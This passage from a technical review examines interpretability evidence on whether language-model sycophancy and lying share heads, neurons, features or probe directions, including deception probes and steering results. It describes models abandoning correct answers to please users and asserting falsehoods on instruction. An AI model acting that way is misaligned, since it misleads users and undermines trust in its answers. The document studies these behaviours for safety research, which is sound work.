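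The small number of MLP blocks partly explains this result. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranks the blocks so highly that a typical circuit contains about 22 of them. Any two sets of 22 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 18, so their Jaccard index can't be below .69. Li and Subramani found identical circuits for the name task and the logic task in the Gemma family. A model without most of its MLP blocks would probably fail at almost anything, so a gap close to zero is unsurprising there.

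But the Llama and Qwen models have the same problem. Their circuits contain many more heads, and two tasks share a little under half of the components in their combined circuits, but the specificity gap with EAP-IG is still only between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros raised the mean gap across all five models only from 0.7 to 1.6.

Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six circuits shared in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which usually means that it contributes little. Another divides its attention between that marker and the body of the prompt, including the labels of multiple-choice options. The third attends to whatever matters in the task, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in a sentence, so it could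 plausibly appear in the circuit for almost any benchmark.

Each of the six circuits in this model contains roughly 30 to 45 heads, but all six share only three. This suggests that comparing heads alone gives a lower baseline overlap than comparing heads and MLP blocks together, and helps explain why Merullo and colleagues found such a large difference between related and unrelated tasks.

Excluding the shared components and studying only those that belong to one of two circuits does not reliably isolate what is specific to a task. When Li and Subramani removed only those unshared components, they usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

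The remedy worked better for Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained models to choose the next step in short logical proofs that required either one rule or a combination of rules. They then removed the components found in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%, so the difference between the circuits did correspond to a difference between the tasks. This model was unusual, however, because the researchers had forced 75% of its weights to be zero, which tends to make circuits smaller and easier to separate.

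### Neurons are specific but inconsistent

Removing a task's own neuron circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit did, which seems to favor using neurons over heads and MLP blocks. But neuron circuits leave out most of what the model uses on any one prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of neurons for a single prompt is about 24,000 neurons, while only about 2,200 are in the top 10% for at least half of a typical task's prompts.

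Low overlap between two neuron circuits is weak evidence that the tasks are distinct. The circuits could differ even if the model uses many of the same neurons for particular prompts from both tasks. A label such as "addition" may also cover many small procedures, each handling some of the problems. Two prompts from the same benchmark might then have little more in common at the neuron level than two prompts from different benchmarks.

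The parts that recur most often don't always produce the behaviour. Removing the neuron circuit for the name task didn't change accuracy on that task. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features, which gave similar results to neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy perfect, but removing the highest-scoring features for each individual prompt made the correct name more than 100,000 times less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

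Safety benchmarks built from templates could have the same problem. If a sycophancy benchmark follows every answer with "Are you sure?", the features that recur across items may represent that phrase, while the features that make the model change its answer may vary with the subject. Removing the supposed sycophancy circuit and measuring how often the model still changes its answer would reveal the mistake.

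### Method variance inside the model

The three multiple-choice tasks show that a shared format can increase overlap even when tasks require different abilities. CopyColors only requires the model to find a colour in the prompt, while the ARC questions require some knowledge of science. With RelP, their circuits of heads and MLP blocks still had Jaccard indices of .46 to .86, depending on the model, compared with an average of about .38 for all pairs of tasks. This overlap is the internal equivalent of method variance, the part of the variation in scores that comes from how a test measures an ability.

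Reordering the options in the prompt pairs makes this more likely because it favours components that select a letter. Two safety benchmarks that ask the model to choose between A and B would probably overlap for the same reason, even if their questions covered different topics.

Format has a much weaker effect at the level of neurons. The indices between CopyColors and the ARC tasks were at most .19, while those between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge were .35 to .56. The higher indices may reflect scientific knowledge, but the two ARC tasks also come from the same benchmark and have the same style of question, and the name task shows that recurring neurons can reflect the template.

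A better way to separate format from ability is to vary them independently, as Campbell and Fiske recommended for psychological tests. Kisako and colleagues did this with ten tasks in five models. Three of the tasks are enough to explain the design:

| Task | Example prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculate from digits** | The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 |
| **Calculate from words** | The answer to two times one plus three | five |
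| **Write out the expression** | The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |

The first two tasks both require calculation but have no numerals or number words in common, while the first and third start from the same expression but require different abilities. In Kisako and colleagues' results, overlap depended more on the required ability than on the vocabulary. The circuits for the two calculation tasks overlapped more than the circuits for calculating and writing out an expression. The circuits for writing out an expression and for turning words back into digits also overlapped more than most pairs.

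Similarly, circuits for arithmetic did poorly on grammar and word-meaning tasks, and circuits for those tasks did poorly on arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues also tested a pair of tasks that seemed likely to overlap because both require the model to work out how a string of symbols fits together. In one, the model identifies which part of 6 + 2 * 5 is calculated first. In the other, it answers a question about the structure of a short sentence. In their main results for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, neither task's circuit could do the other task well.

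These results are much more favourable to circuits than Li and Subramani's, although both studies used EAP-IG. One likely reason is that Kisako and colleagues compared the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but connect it to different heads. Kisako and colleagues also used smaller circuits, with 2.5% of the connections in the main results. The studies also differ in their tasks and models, so the use of connections may not explain the difference.

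A circuit's size also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for writing out an expression could also do calculations reasonably well, which might suggest a shared ability. This kind of transfer weakened when the researchers instead looked for the smallest circuit that preserved 85% of the behaviour on its own task. They suggest the larger circuit included connections that weren't needed for writing out an expression.

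The broad grouping of the ten tasks was fairly stable across models. When Kisako and colleagues divided the tasks into two to six groups, the average agreement between models was .45 to .63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to support a general conclusion about arithmetic and language, but too low to rely on which group any single task falls into.

### Does overlap predict what a model can do?

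If overlap reflects a shared ability, models that use their usual circuit on a new version of a problem should do better than models that don't. De Varda and colleagues tested this with 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. The median accuracy of their 13 models was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

For each format, the researchers identified the 1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. The average Jaccard index with the neurons for digits was .145 for English, .078 for Spanish and .069 for Italian. This order was the same in all 13 models and matched the order of their accuracy in the three languages. Even the English and digit lists share only about a quarter of their neurons. Two random lists of this length would have an index of about .005.

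Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation across models was .75 for English, .58 for Spanish and .47 for Italian, though the last wasn't statistically significant. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 13 models, and the 95% interval for English runs from about .34 to .92. It's also possible that more capable models have both greater overlap and better accuracy without one causing the other.

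Comparing problems within a single model avoids that difficulty. De Varda and colleagues measured how strongly a model engaged its digit neurons on each problem by adding up those neurons' attribution scores. In English, engagement was significantly higher on problems the model solved than on those it didn't in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of .38. Patching the digit neurons directly supported the same conclusion, so the result doesn't depend only on the approximation behind attribution scores.

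When a model hardly engaged the digit neurons, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it engaged them strongly, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. This makes sense if the calculation needs these neurons but the model can also fail for other reasons, such as misreading the Italian numbers.

The researchers also checked whether simpler measures would predict correctness as well as engagement did. In Llama 3.1 8B, engagement explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, about as much as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.9%). In Spanish, uncertainty explained 20.4% and engagement only 5.3%. Engagement still added information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as two probes trained to predict correctness on problems written in digits.

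The method didn't work when the researchers identified the circuit from problems written in digits that the models couldn't solve. In a comparison of safety benchmarks, the model therefore has to show the behaviour reliably on the reference task. Even then, strong engagement of a circuit found on simple honest answers wouldn't guarantee honesty on a harder benchmark, but a lack of engagement could be a useful warning.

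### One task can have several circuits

The comparisons so far assume that each task has a single circuit. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption with 32 variants of four simple tasks. For example, they changed the name task to use three people instead of two, or the passive voice instead of the active. They found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it also worked on similar variants of the same task, making 136 comparisons across three models.

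Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of the 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, one circuit worked on both variants but the other didn't, and in seven pairs neither circuit worked on the other variant. Some of these failures may be small, because the researchers counted any loss clearly larger than sampling noise as a failure. Others are large. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of .93 on those questions but only .27 on questions about the eighth.

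Circuit overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median Jaccard index was .54 for pairs that worked in both directions, .55 for pairs that worked in one direction and .45 for pairs that worked in neither. Overlap was more informative in the task with the boxes, where both overlap and transfer declined as the boxes got further apart. Overlap may therefore be useful for ranking closely matched prompts within one model, even though no general threshold separates pairs that share a mechanism from pairs that don't.

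Several circuits can also explain the model's behaviour on a single set of prompts equally well. As we saw, EAP-IG and RelP find very different circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Sheng and Fu, searched for alternative circuits by penalising overlap, and found structurally different ones that all reproduced the behaviour. If sycophancy and lying each have several adequate circuits, the overlap measured between them depends partly on which circuits the search happens to return.

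Small decisions in the analysis can also greatly change the measured overlap. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most important attention heads in two versions of their proof model, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The Jaccard index was .666, equivalent to about eight shared heads. But they had ranked the heads by number of connections, and many were tied. Their program broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to select the same low-numbered heads in both models. When they broke ties at random, the index fell to .028.

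This comparison was between two models, not two tasks in one model, and continuous measures such as attribution scores rarely produce exact ties. When Sheng and Fu scored individual weights in a separate analysis, there were no ties at the cutoff, and the overlap between heads was close to chance. Still, an overlap of .666 can come from a line of code that researchers may not think to report.

A second measure, which grouped connections by layer and type, had a similar problem. Its overlap between the two models was .163, but random selection weighted by the same scores gave .155. The .78 to .80 agreement between repeated extractions from one model was also less impressive than it seemed, because a random baseline reached .75 to .77 in the sparse model.

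### Little overlap, but compatible computations

Low overlap can be misleading even when the circuits are accurate. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied tasks that involve moving around a cycle, such as finding the day two days after Monday or the month two months after March. In Qwen2.5 7B, they found a small set of neurons in one layer for each of seven such tasks. The sets overlapped little (median Jaccard index of .122).

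The researchers then tested whether the model could use activations from one task in another. For example, while the model worked on a problem about months, they switched off the neurons in the weekday circuit and measured how much less strongly the model favoured the right month. Next, they set those neurons to their activations from a weekday problem. This recovered much more of the loss when the weekday problem involved the same movement, such as two steps forward, than when it involved a different one. The difference was .651, on a scale where 1 means full recovery.

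So the weekday neurons carried something the model could use in month tasks, provided the operation matched. The result also implies that the model already used the weekday neurons to some extent in month tasks, although most of them weren't in the month circuit. Counting shared neurons would not have revealed either fact.

A large restoration score can describe a small effect, because the score is a fraction of the damage the researchers caused by switching off the neurons. Only three of the seven circuits still met the researchers' standard on new prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B provided too few comparisons for a proper test. Desai and Pendharkar also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who traced several cyclic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B to the same 28 neurons. The low overlap in Qwen may therefore be specific to that model, or result from searching for each task's neurons separately.

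### Features depend on the dictionary

Sparse autoencoder features may not avoid these problems, even though each one is supposed to represent a single idea. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether there is one correct list of features. They trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved features from one to another. Some features in the larger autoencoders added information that the smaller ones had missed, so the smaller lists were incomplete.

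Other features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. A second autoencoder, trained on the features themselves, split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Combinations arise because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. It can represent a blue square with one feature for blue squares instead of two separate features for "blue" and "square".

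The size of the dictionary affects overlap. Suppose one task involves blue squares and another involves blue circles. In a small dictionary, the first task uses "blue" and "square" and the second uses "blue" and "circle", so they share one of three features and their Jaccard index is .33. In a large dictionary, the tasks use "blue square" and "blue circle", and their index is 0, even though the model is the same. In a safety comparison, a feature for false claims might split into one for the user's false claims and one for the model's, and the overlap between sycophancy and lying would disappear.

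Leask and colleagues recommend trying sparse autoencoders of several sizes to see which suits the task. When comparing benchmarks, it would be sensible to report the overlap at each size, because a finding that two benchmarks overlap more than unrelated ones do is much more convincing if it holds at every size than if it holds at only one.

### Which uses of overlap survive?

A single overlap score can't establish whether two benchmarks measure the same construct. The useful comparison is whether two tasks overlap more with each other than with suitable controls, using the same model, scoring method, component type and circuit size throughout. The controls need to include an unrelated task in the same format, because almost any two multiple-choice benchmarks would look similar when compared with a task in a different format.

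For example, suppose a yes-or-no sycophancy benchmark and a yes-or-no lying benchmark have circuits with a Jaccard index of .50. If the index between sycophancy and yes-or-no geography questions is .45, most of the overlap between sycophancy and lying probably has nothing to do with honesty or pleasing the user. If the index with geography is only .15, a shared mechanism is a serious possibility. A second scoring method should then also show that sycophancy overlaps more with lying than with geography, even if it selects different components.

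High overlap between circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks is weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing, since tasks as different as addition and science questions also have it. Different neurons can support compatible computations, so low overlap between neurons is also weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different things. Comparing the connections between components has worked better on arithmetic and language tasks, but there is less evidence on how well it works for subtler distinctions.

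A stronger claim still requires removing the shared parts and finding that both behaviours suffer much more than the controls.

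## Do sycophancy and lying use the same components?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on this question. Pandey found that, in twelve open models, many of the attention heads that rank highest for sycophancy also rank highest for lying. Ying and colleagues found that probes that detect falsehood in many kinds of statement barely beat chance when a model says something false to agree with its user. Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

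When a model agrees with a user who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may not represent the claim as false once the user has made it, or it may represent the claim as false and agree anyway. Pandey concludes that the model does the latter. If Pandey is right, the answer is close to a lie as MASK defines it, a statement that contradicts the model's own belief, and a sycophancy benchmark partly measures honesty.

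### The overlap in twelve models

The twelve models came from five companies and had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Pandey split 400 trivia items in half, using one half for the sycophancy prompts and the other for lying, which here means judging whether a statement is true. No fact appeared in both tasks, so the overlap couldn't come from heads that only process particular facts, such as those about Australian cities.

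Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed between wrong and right answers. The two tasks shared between 40% (Phi-4) and 87% (Gemma 2 2B) of their top heads, with a median of 67%. A second set of trivia questions gave almost the same rankings in the two models where Pandey tried it.

Activation patching gave more mixed results. Of the top 15 heads for each task, the two tasks shared 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 10 in Gemma 2 2B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama overlap is the best measured of the three, because it is based on 150 pairs of prompts and the others on 30 each.

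In Gemma 2 2B, Pandey measured the effect of 275 connections between heads on each task, and the two sets of effects correlated at .993. In Phi-4, the correlations between sycophancy, judging statements and lying on instruction were .988 to .995. Yet the tasks shared the smallest proportion of heads in Phi-4, which suggests that a few strong connections produce most of the correlation. If five connections have large effects on both tasks and 270 have almost none, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the 270 small effects are unrelated. Pandey doesn't report this correlation for an unrelated task that also ends in a yes or no, so the strong connections might only produce the yes-or-no answer.

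### Silencing the shared heads

Pandey next set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B to zero, and sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%. These heads therefore reduce sycophancy in this model, plausibly by carrying a signal that the user is wrong. Accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% to 70%).

This result is odd if the tasks share a mechanism, because removing an error signal that both needed should have damaged both. Pandey concludes that the model needs the heads to resist a user but not to evaluate facts. If so, the two tasks share heads, but only the sycophancy score depends on them. It would be a mistake to drop the true-or-false benchmark as redundant because of this overlap, since the sycophancy score nearly tripled while the true-or-false score stayed the same.

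Alternatively, silencing the heads may have affected both tasks, but the effect did not show in the accuracy score. In a hypothetical case, the model originally accepts 80% of true statements and rejects 58% of false ones, so its accuracy is 69% on equal numbers of each. If silencing the heads makes it more inclined to say "true", those figures might become 95% and 45%, for an accuracy of 70%. The model would then accept more falsehoods in both tasks, but only the sycophancy score would show this, because the user is wrong in every prompt that counts towards it.

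Pandey reports only overall accuracy, so the published figures can't rule this out. Reporting behaviour separately for true and false items would settle the matter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies truth probes in models told to deceive, recommends this practice.

Two of Pandey's other results make a general shift towards "yes" more plausible. When Pandey translated the direction common to both tasks into vocabulary, one end promoted words such as "none" and "nothing", and the other promoted "yep" and "agreed". Qwen3 8B originally agreed with every wrong user and judged statements with 50% accuracy. A model that answered "yes" or "true" to everything would get these scores. Silencing the shared heads lowered its sycophancy by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma, and left its accuracy at 50%. Pandey counts this as preserved accuracy, but the model was no better than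 guessing to begin with.

The shared heads matter more than arbitrary ones, at least in some models. In Gemma 2 2B, silencing other heads with equally large output weights shifted the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing only about a sixth as much as silencing the shared heads did. In Mistral 7B, it shifted the preference about two-thirds as much, so the shared heads are much less distinctive in that model.

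In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Pandey attributes this to large models having spare heads that do the same job. Restoring the shared heads' normal outputs in a corrupted run did recover some of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, but only about 13%.

Removing the whole sycophancy direction from the residual stream had a larger effect, raising sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B from 10.5% to 100%, although a model that had lost the ability to say no would also reach 100%. In Mistral 7B, however, removing the lying direction lowered sycophancy by 14%. If that direction signaled that the user was wrong, removing it should have raised sycophancy.

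### Lying on instruction

Judging a statement isn't lying in the ordinary sense, but Pandey's third task comes closer. Its prompt describes the model as a dishonest assistant and asks it to assert a wrong answer. The comparison prompt describes an honest assistant and asks for the truth. Seven models did all three tasks.

| Model | Top heads shared by sycophancy and judging statements | Top heads shared by sycophancy and lying on instruction |
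|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 87% | 40% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 62% | 27% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 75% | 34% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 74% | 74% |
| **Phi-4** | 40% | 25% |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 72% | 62% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 71% | 36% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the 40% overlap between sycophancy and lying on instruction is six heads, or 5.5 times chance. This is within Pandey's baseline of four to seven times chance for unrelated tasks, so by this measure sycophancy has no more in common with deliberate lying than with unrelated tasks. The overlap in Gemma 2 9B, 7.0 times chance, also does not exceed this baseline.

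The overlap reaches 25.7 times chance in Llama 3.3 70B, but such multiples grow with the number of heads, so the percentage of top heads shared is a better guide. In a model with 208 heads, an overlap of four to seven times chance means that two tasks share about 29% to 50% of their top heads. If unrelated tasks share a similar percentage in other models, only Qwen3 8B and Mixtral clearly exceed it for lying on instruction, and Qwen3 8B is the model that seemed to say yes to everything.

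The instructed-lying task may understate the overlap, though. Its two prompts differ in the role and task they assign as well as in honesty, so heads that respond to instructions could displace truth-related heads from the list. A better comparison would use matched instructions and check that the model could have answered truthfully. For now, Pandey's results give much stronger evidence that sycophancy is linked to recognising false statements than that it is linked to telling lies.

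### Agreeing with opinions

Pandey also compared agreement and disagreement with contested opinions, which have no correct answer. The number of heads that ranked near the top for sycophancy, judging statements and opinions was between 51 and 1,755 times what would be expected by chance. The lower figure is for Gemma 2 2B, where the three tasks shared four heads. In Llama 3.3 70B, they shared 29 of the top 72.

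However, the heads carried different information for opinions than for facts. The opinion direction was nearly orthogonal to the factual ones, while the directions for sycophancy and judging statements had cosines between .44 and .73 in the six models tested. Silencing the common heads had small and inconsistent effects on opinions. Agreement with them fell by 6.5 points in Llama 3.3 70B and rose slightly in Gemma 2 2B.

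Pandey takes the difference in direction as evidence that the factual overlap isn't just a general-purpose truth direction. But directions are also sensitive to wording. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared prompts in which a wrong opinion belonged to the user ("I believe") with prompts in which it belonged to somebody else ("They believe"). Models adopted the wrong opinion more often when it was the user's, by 13.6% on average. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the two kinds of prompt were close to orthogonal (cosine −.04 for expert speakers). Both kinds test whether the model adopts a wrong opinion, and few people would say they measure different constructs. A cosine near zero between two benchmarks could therefore reflect a difference in grammar.

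### Truth probes and sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues tested how far a model's representation of truth extends across different types of statements. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical. They trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on each type and tested it on the others. Each probe had an AUC above .95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four.

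The model switched to the supposed expert's answer on 8.5% of the science and mathematics questions, and did so less often when it had been confident or correct at first. The truth probes had an AUC of only about .55 on these answers. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also did poorly on ordinary truths.

The covariance-weighted cosine predicted this pattern much better than the plain cosine. Most pairs of probes had a plain cosine near zero, whether they transferred almost perfectly (.99 from definitional to empirical truth) or badly (.60 from sycophancy to definitional truth).

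Even so, a single probe trained on all the datasets also detected sycophantic lies, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But such a probe could work even if the model represented sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods differently. Suppose ordinary falsehoods differ from truths only along one axis, and sycophantic lies differ from honest answers only along a second, perpendicular axis. The diagonal direction (1, 1) will separate both pairs. A space with 8,192 dimensions has plenty of room for such combinations.

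Ying and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that don't generalise. They trained a probe on all the datasets, took its direction *d* (scaled to length 1), and replaced each activation *x* with

*x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*

which removes everything along *d*. They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process. The first general direction they found had accuracies from .85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on each dataset separately. These probes still worked on their own datasets but mostly fell close to chance on the others.

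Between the extremes, they found directions that some types of truth shared and others didn't. After they erased the information about one type, probes for the other types remained perfect on their own data, but some of those probes no longer transferred to datasets they had handled before. Two honesty benchmarks can therefore share some truth directions and differ in others, so it may be a mistake to ask whether both depend on a single truth direction.

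The general direction also had the wrong effect on behaviour. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along it, the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one fell by about 7%, while directions specific to one dataset raised them by about 5% on average. These effects are small. However, the sycophancy direction reduced the model's preference for correct answers even more than the general one did.

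A direction that helps detect falsehood may therefore not help control it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar difference between detecting and controlling deception.

### Why the probe results differ

Pandey also trained probes on sycophancy and tested them on true and false statements. The AUC was .85 in Qwen3 8B, .84 in Mistral 7B and .83 in Gemma 2 2B, far above Ying and colleagues' .55. It was only .61 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

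| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy examples** | All prompts in which the user is wrong | Only cases in which the model adopted the user's answer |
| **Comparison** | The user is right | The user prefers the model's original answer |
| **Where the probe reads** | Last token of the prompt | Average over the tokens of the model's answer |
| **Depth in the network** | About 85% of the way through | About 40% of the way through in Llama 3.3 70B |
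| **Models** | Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 |

Pandey attributes the difference to the type of probe, arguing that a probe trained on the full residual stream picks up details specific to its own task, while the difference between average activations captures only what the tasks share. But the paper describes the probe that reached .83 in Gemma as a logistic regression on the full residual stream, which should transfer poorly under this explanation. The explanation could still be correct for some models, but it can't account for these numbers.

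The choice of layer matters more than either study's main result suggests. Another of Pandey's experiments used layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B instead of layer 22 and got an AUC of .674. Moving eight layers therefore closes more than half of the gap between .83 and .55.

The two studies may well agree if they tested the same models at the same layers. Qwen2.5 is the only family for which both report probe transfer, and Pandey's AUC of .61 there is close to Ying and colleagues' results. Pandey reports no probe transfer for any Llama model.

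The two studies also chose different examples, which could explain part of the difference in Gemma. Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model agreed with the user without any intervention. If silencing the error signal makes a model agree, the signal is probably weaker than usual in those cases. Pandey kept every prompt with a wrong user. Gemma 2 2B resisted the user in 72% of them, so a probe trained on them could learn mainly from errors that the model was about to correct.

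Researchers often label sycophancy examples by whether the user is wrong. In the sycophancy data for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), both examples in a pair have the same assistant reply, such as "Yes, that's right", and differ only in whether the user's claim is true. As with Pandey's prompts, a probe can succeed on these pairs just by detecting false claims.

### Truthfulness and resistance to doubt

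Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, labeled examples by what the model did. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions about common misconceptions, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%. The researchers trained probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned correct answers from cases where it kept them, then compared the probes' directions in Gemma with a direction for truthful answers from earlier research.

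About a third of the top 32 heads for sycophancy were also among the top 32 for truthfulness, and the average cosine between the two directions in each head was −0.22. A negative cosine is expected if the two are related, since the sycophancy direction points towards giving in and the truthfulness direction towards the truth, but the relation is weak.

The effects on behaviour are more informative. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but didn't change how often it abandoned a correct answer. Steering against the sycophancy direction reduced that rate with little effect on accuracy. Researchers could therefore change each score with little or no effect on the other, which is good evidence that the two benchmarks measure at least partly different things in this model.

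Pandey attributes the low overlap to Genadi and colleagues' prompts, and says the twelve-model study avoided the problem by using identical templates for both tasks. But the templates in the study's appendix aren't identical, since only one includes a user's opinion.

A better reason to be careful about comparing the studies is that Genadi and colleagues may have studied a different mechanism from Pandey's under the same label. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same heads carry a user's influence when its form changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, eight of the top ten early heads stayed the same whether the user named a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, in a free-form question or in reply to the model's first answer. When the user only expressed doubt, as in Genadi and colleagues' prompts, four of the ten were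 the same.

### Does the model register the error?

Pandey concludes that models notice an error and agree anyway. That conclusion requires the error signal to be readable in the cases where the model agrees with the error, not just on average.

Wang and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B into a provisional answer. The model developed a strong preference for the correct answer, mostly from around layer 16, when the prompt contained no user opinion, but that preference never became strong when the prompt included a wrong opinion. Pandey cites this study as an earlier example of the model overriding its stored knowledge, but the results fit at least as well with the opinion preventing the correct answer from forming.

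Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern using patching. In the same model, the user's opinion entered the last token's activations at around layer 12, and the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. Later heads that normally carried the correct answer carried the user's answer instead. The opinion seems to redirect retrieval before it finishes, so there may be no completed correct answer to override.

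These methods look for the answer that the model is about to give. The model could represent the fact that the user's claim is false in some other form, and Pandey's probes may be detecting that. In Qwen3 8B, the probe trained on sycophancy prompts separated true from false statements with an AUC of .85, even though the model's answers didn't separate them at all. This is evidence that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. But Qwen3 8B apparently said yes regardless of the task, so pressure from the user may not have caused the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers.

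Pandey also tracked provisional answers through the layers of three models, subtracting the average for trials where the model gave in from the average for trials where it resisted. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, this difference peaked before the final layer and then shrank, but Llama 3.1 70B showed no such early peak. Pandey interprets the peak as a correct judgement that later layers override. The difference alone can't show this, because the model may never have favoured the correct answer in the trials where it gave in.

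Chen and colleagues think that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness, because Pandey compared users who were right with users who were wrong. They found other heads, in earlier layers, that carry the user's opinion. Removing a few of these from Llama 3.1 8B eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions that didn't include a user's opinion. Removing Pandey's heads from Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, increased sycophancy.

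Together, these results suggest that a sycophancy score depends on two opposing factors: how strongly the user's opinion influences the answer, and how strongly the model represents that opinion as wrong. A true-or-false benchmark also depends on the second factor, but its questions include no user opinion. Two models could therefore get the same sycophancy score for different reasons, one because it detects few errors and the other because the user's opinion influences its answers too strongly. The shared heads would be relevant to the first model's problem but not very relevant to the second's.

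### What post-training changes

Llama 3.3 70B is Meta's update of Llama 3.1 70B, with the same pretrained weights and new post-training. In Pandey's tests, sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3. The number of top heads that sycophancy shares with judging statements hardly changed, from 57 out of 72 to 51.

Removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. The newer model had more room to get worse, but its increase was also larger as a share of the maximum possible increase, at about 28% compared with about 17% for the older model. Pandey concludes that the new post-training masked the mechanism without removing it.

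The overlap also persisted when sycophancy went up. Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B with different post-training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral in Pandey's tests, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks was almost the same (.846 in Mistral and .848 in Zephyr). Pandey then trained Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B to disagree with users who were wrong. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma, while probe transfer from sycophancy to true and false statements changed by at most .026.

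Ying and colleagues found that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Truth probes had an AUC of .74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but .62 and .59, respectively, in the chat versions. They suggest that this change might explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

These findings are compatible. The two Llama models Pandey compared had both been post-trained, while Ying and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. Pandey also didn't compare the sycophancy and lying directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The same heads could remain important for both tasks while post-training changed what they wrote.

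It is less certain that the representation changed than that the heads persisted. Ying and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so the two versions may represent sycophantic lies similarly while the probes detect different signals. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends applying one fixed direction to both conditions before concluding that a representation has changed. In two pairs of Qwen2.5 models, the separation appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily.

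Post-training does not always increase sycophancy. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how often models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Most pretrained models can barely answer questions in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon, and post-training appears to increase this behavior. When Gupta and colleagues gave the pretrained and post-trained versions the questions as plain text, post-training reduced the behavior in four of six models and increased it in one.

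In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they gave without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the hint had changed. These heads already existed in the pretrained models. Copying their query and output weights from a pretrained model into the finished assistant made almost no difference, so post-training can't have built the behaviour into those weights. About 200 ordinary examples of an assistant at work, none containing a hint, were enough to make a pretrained model follow hints in a chat format.

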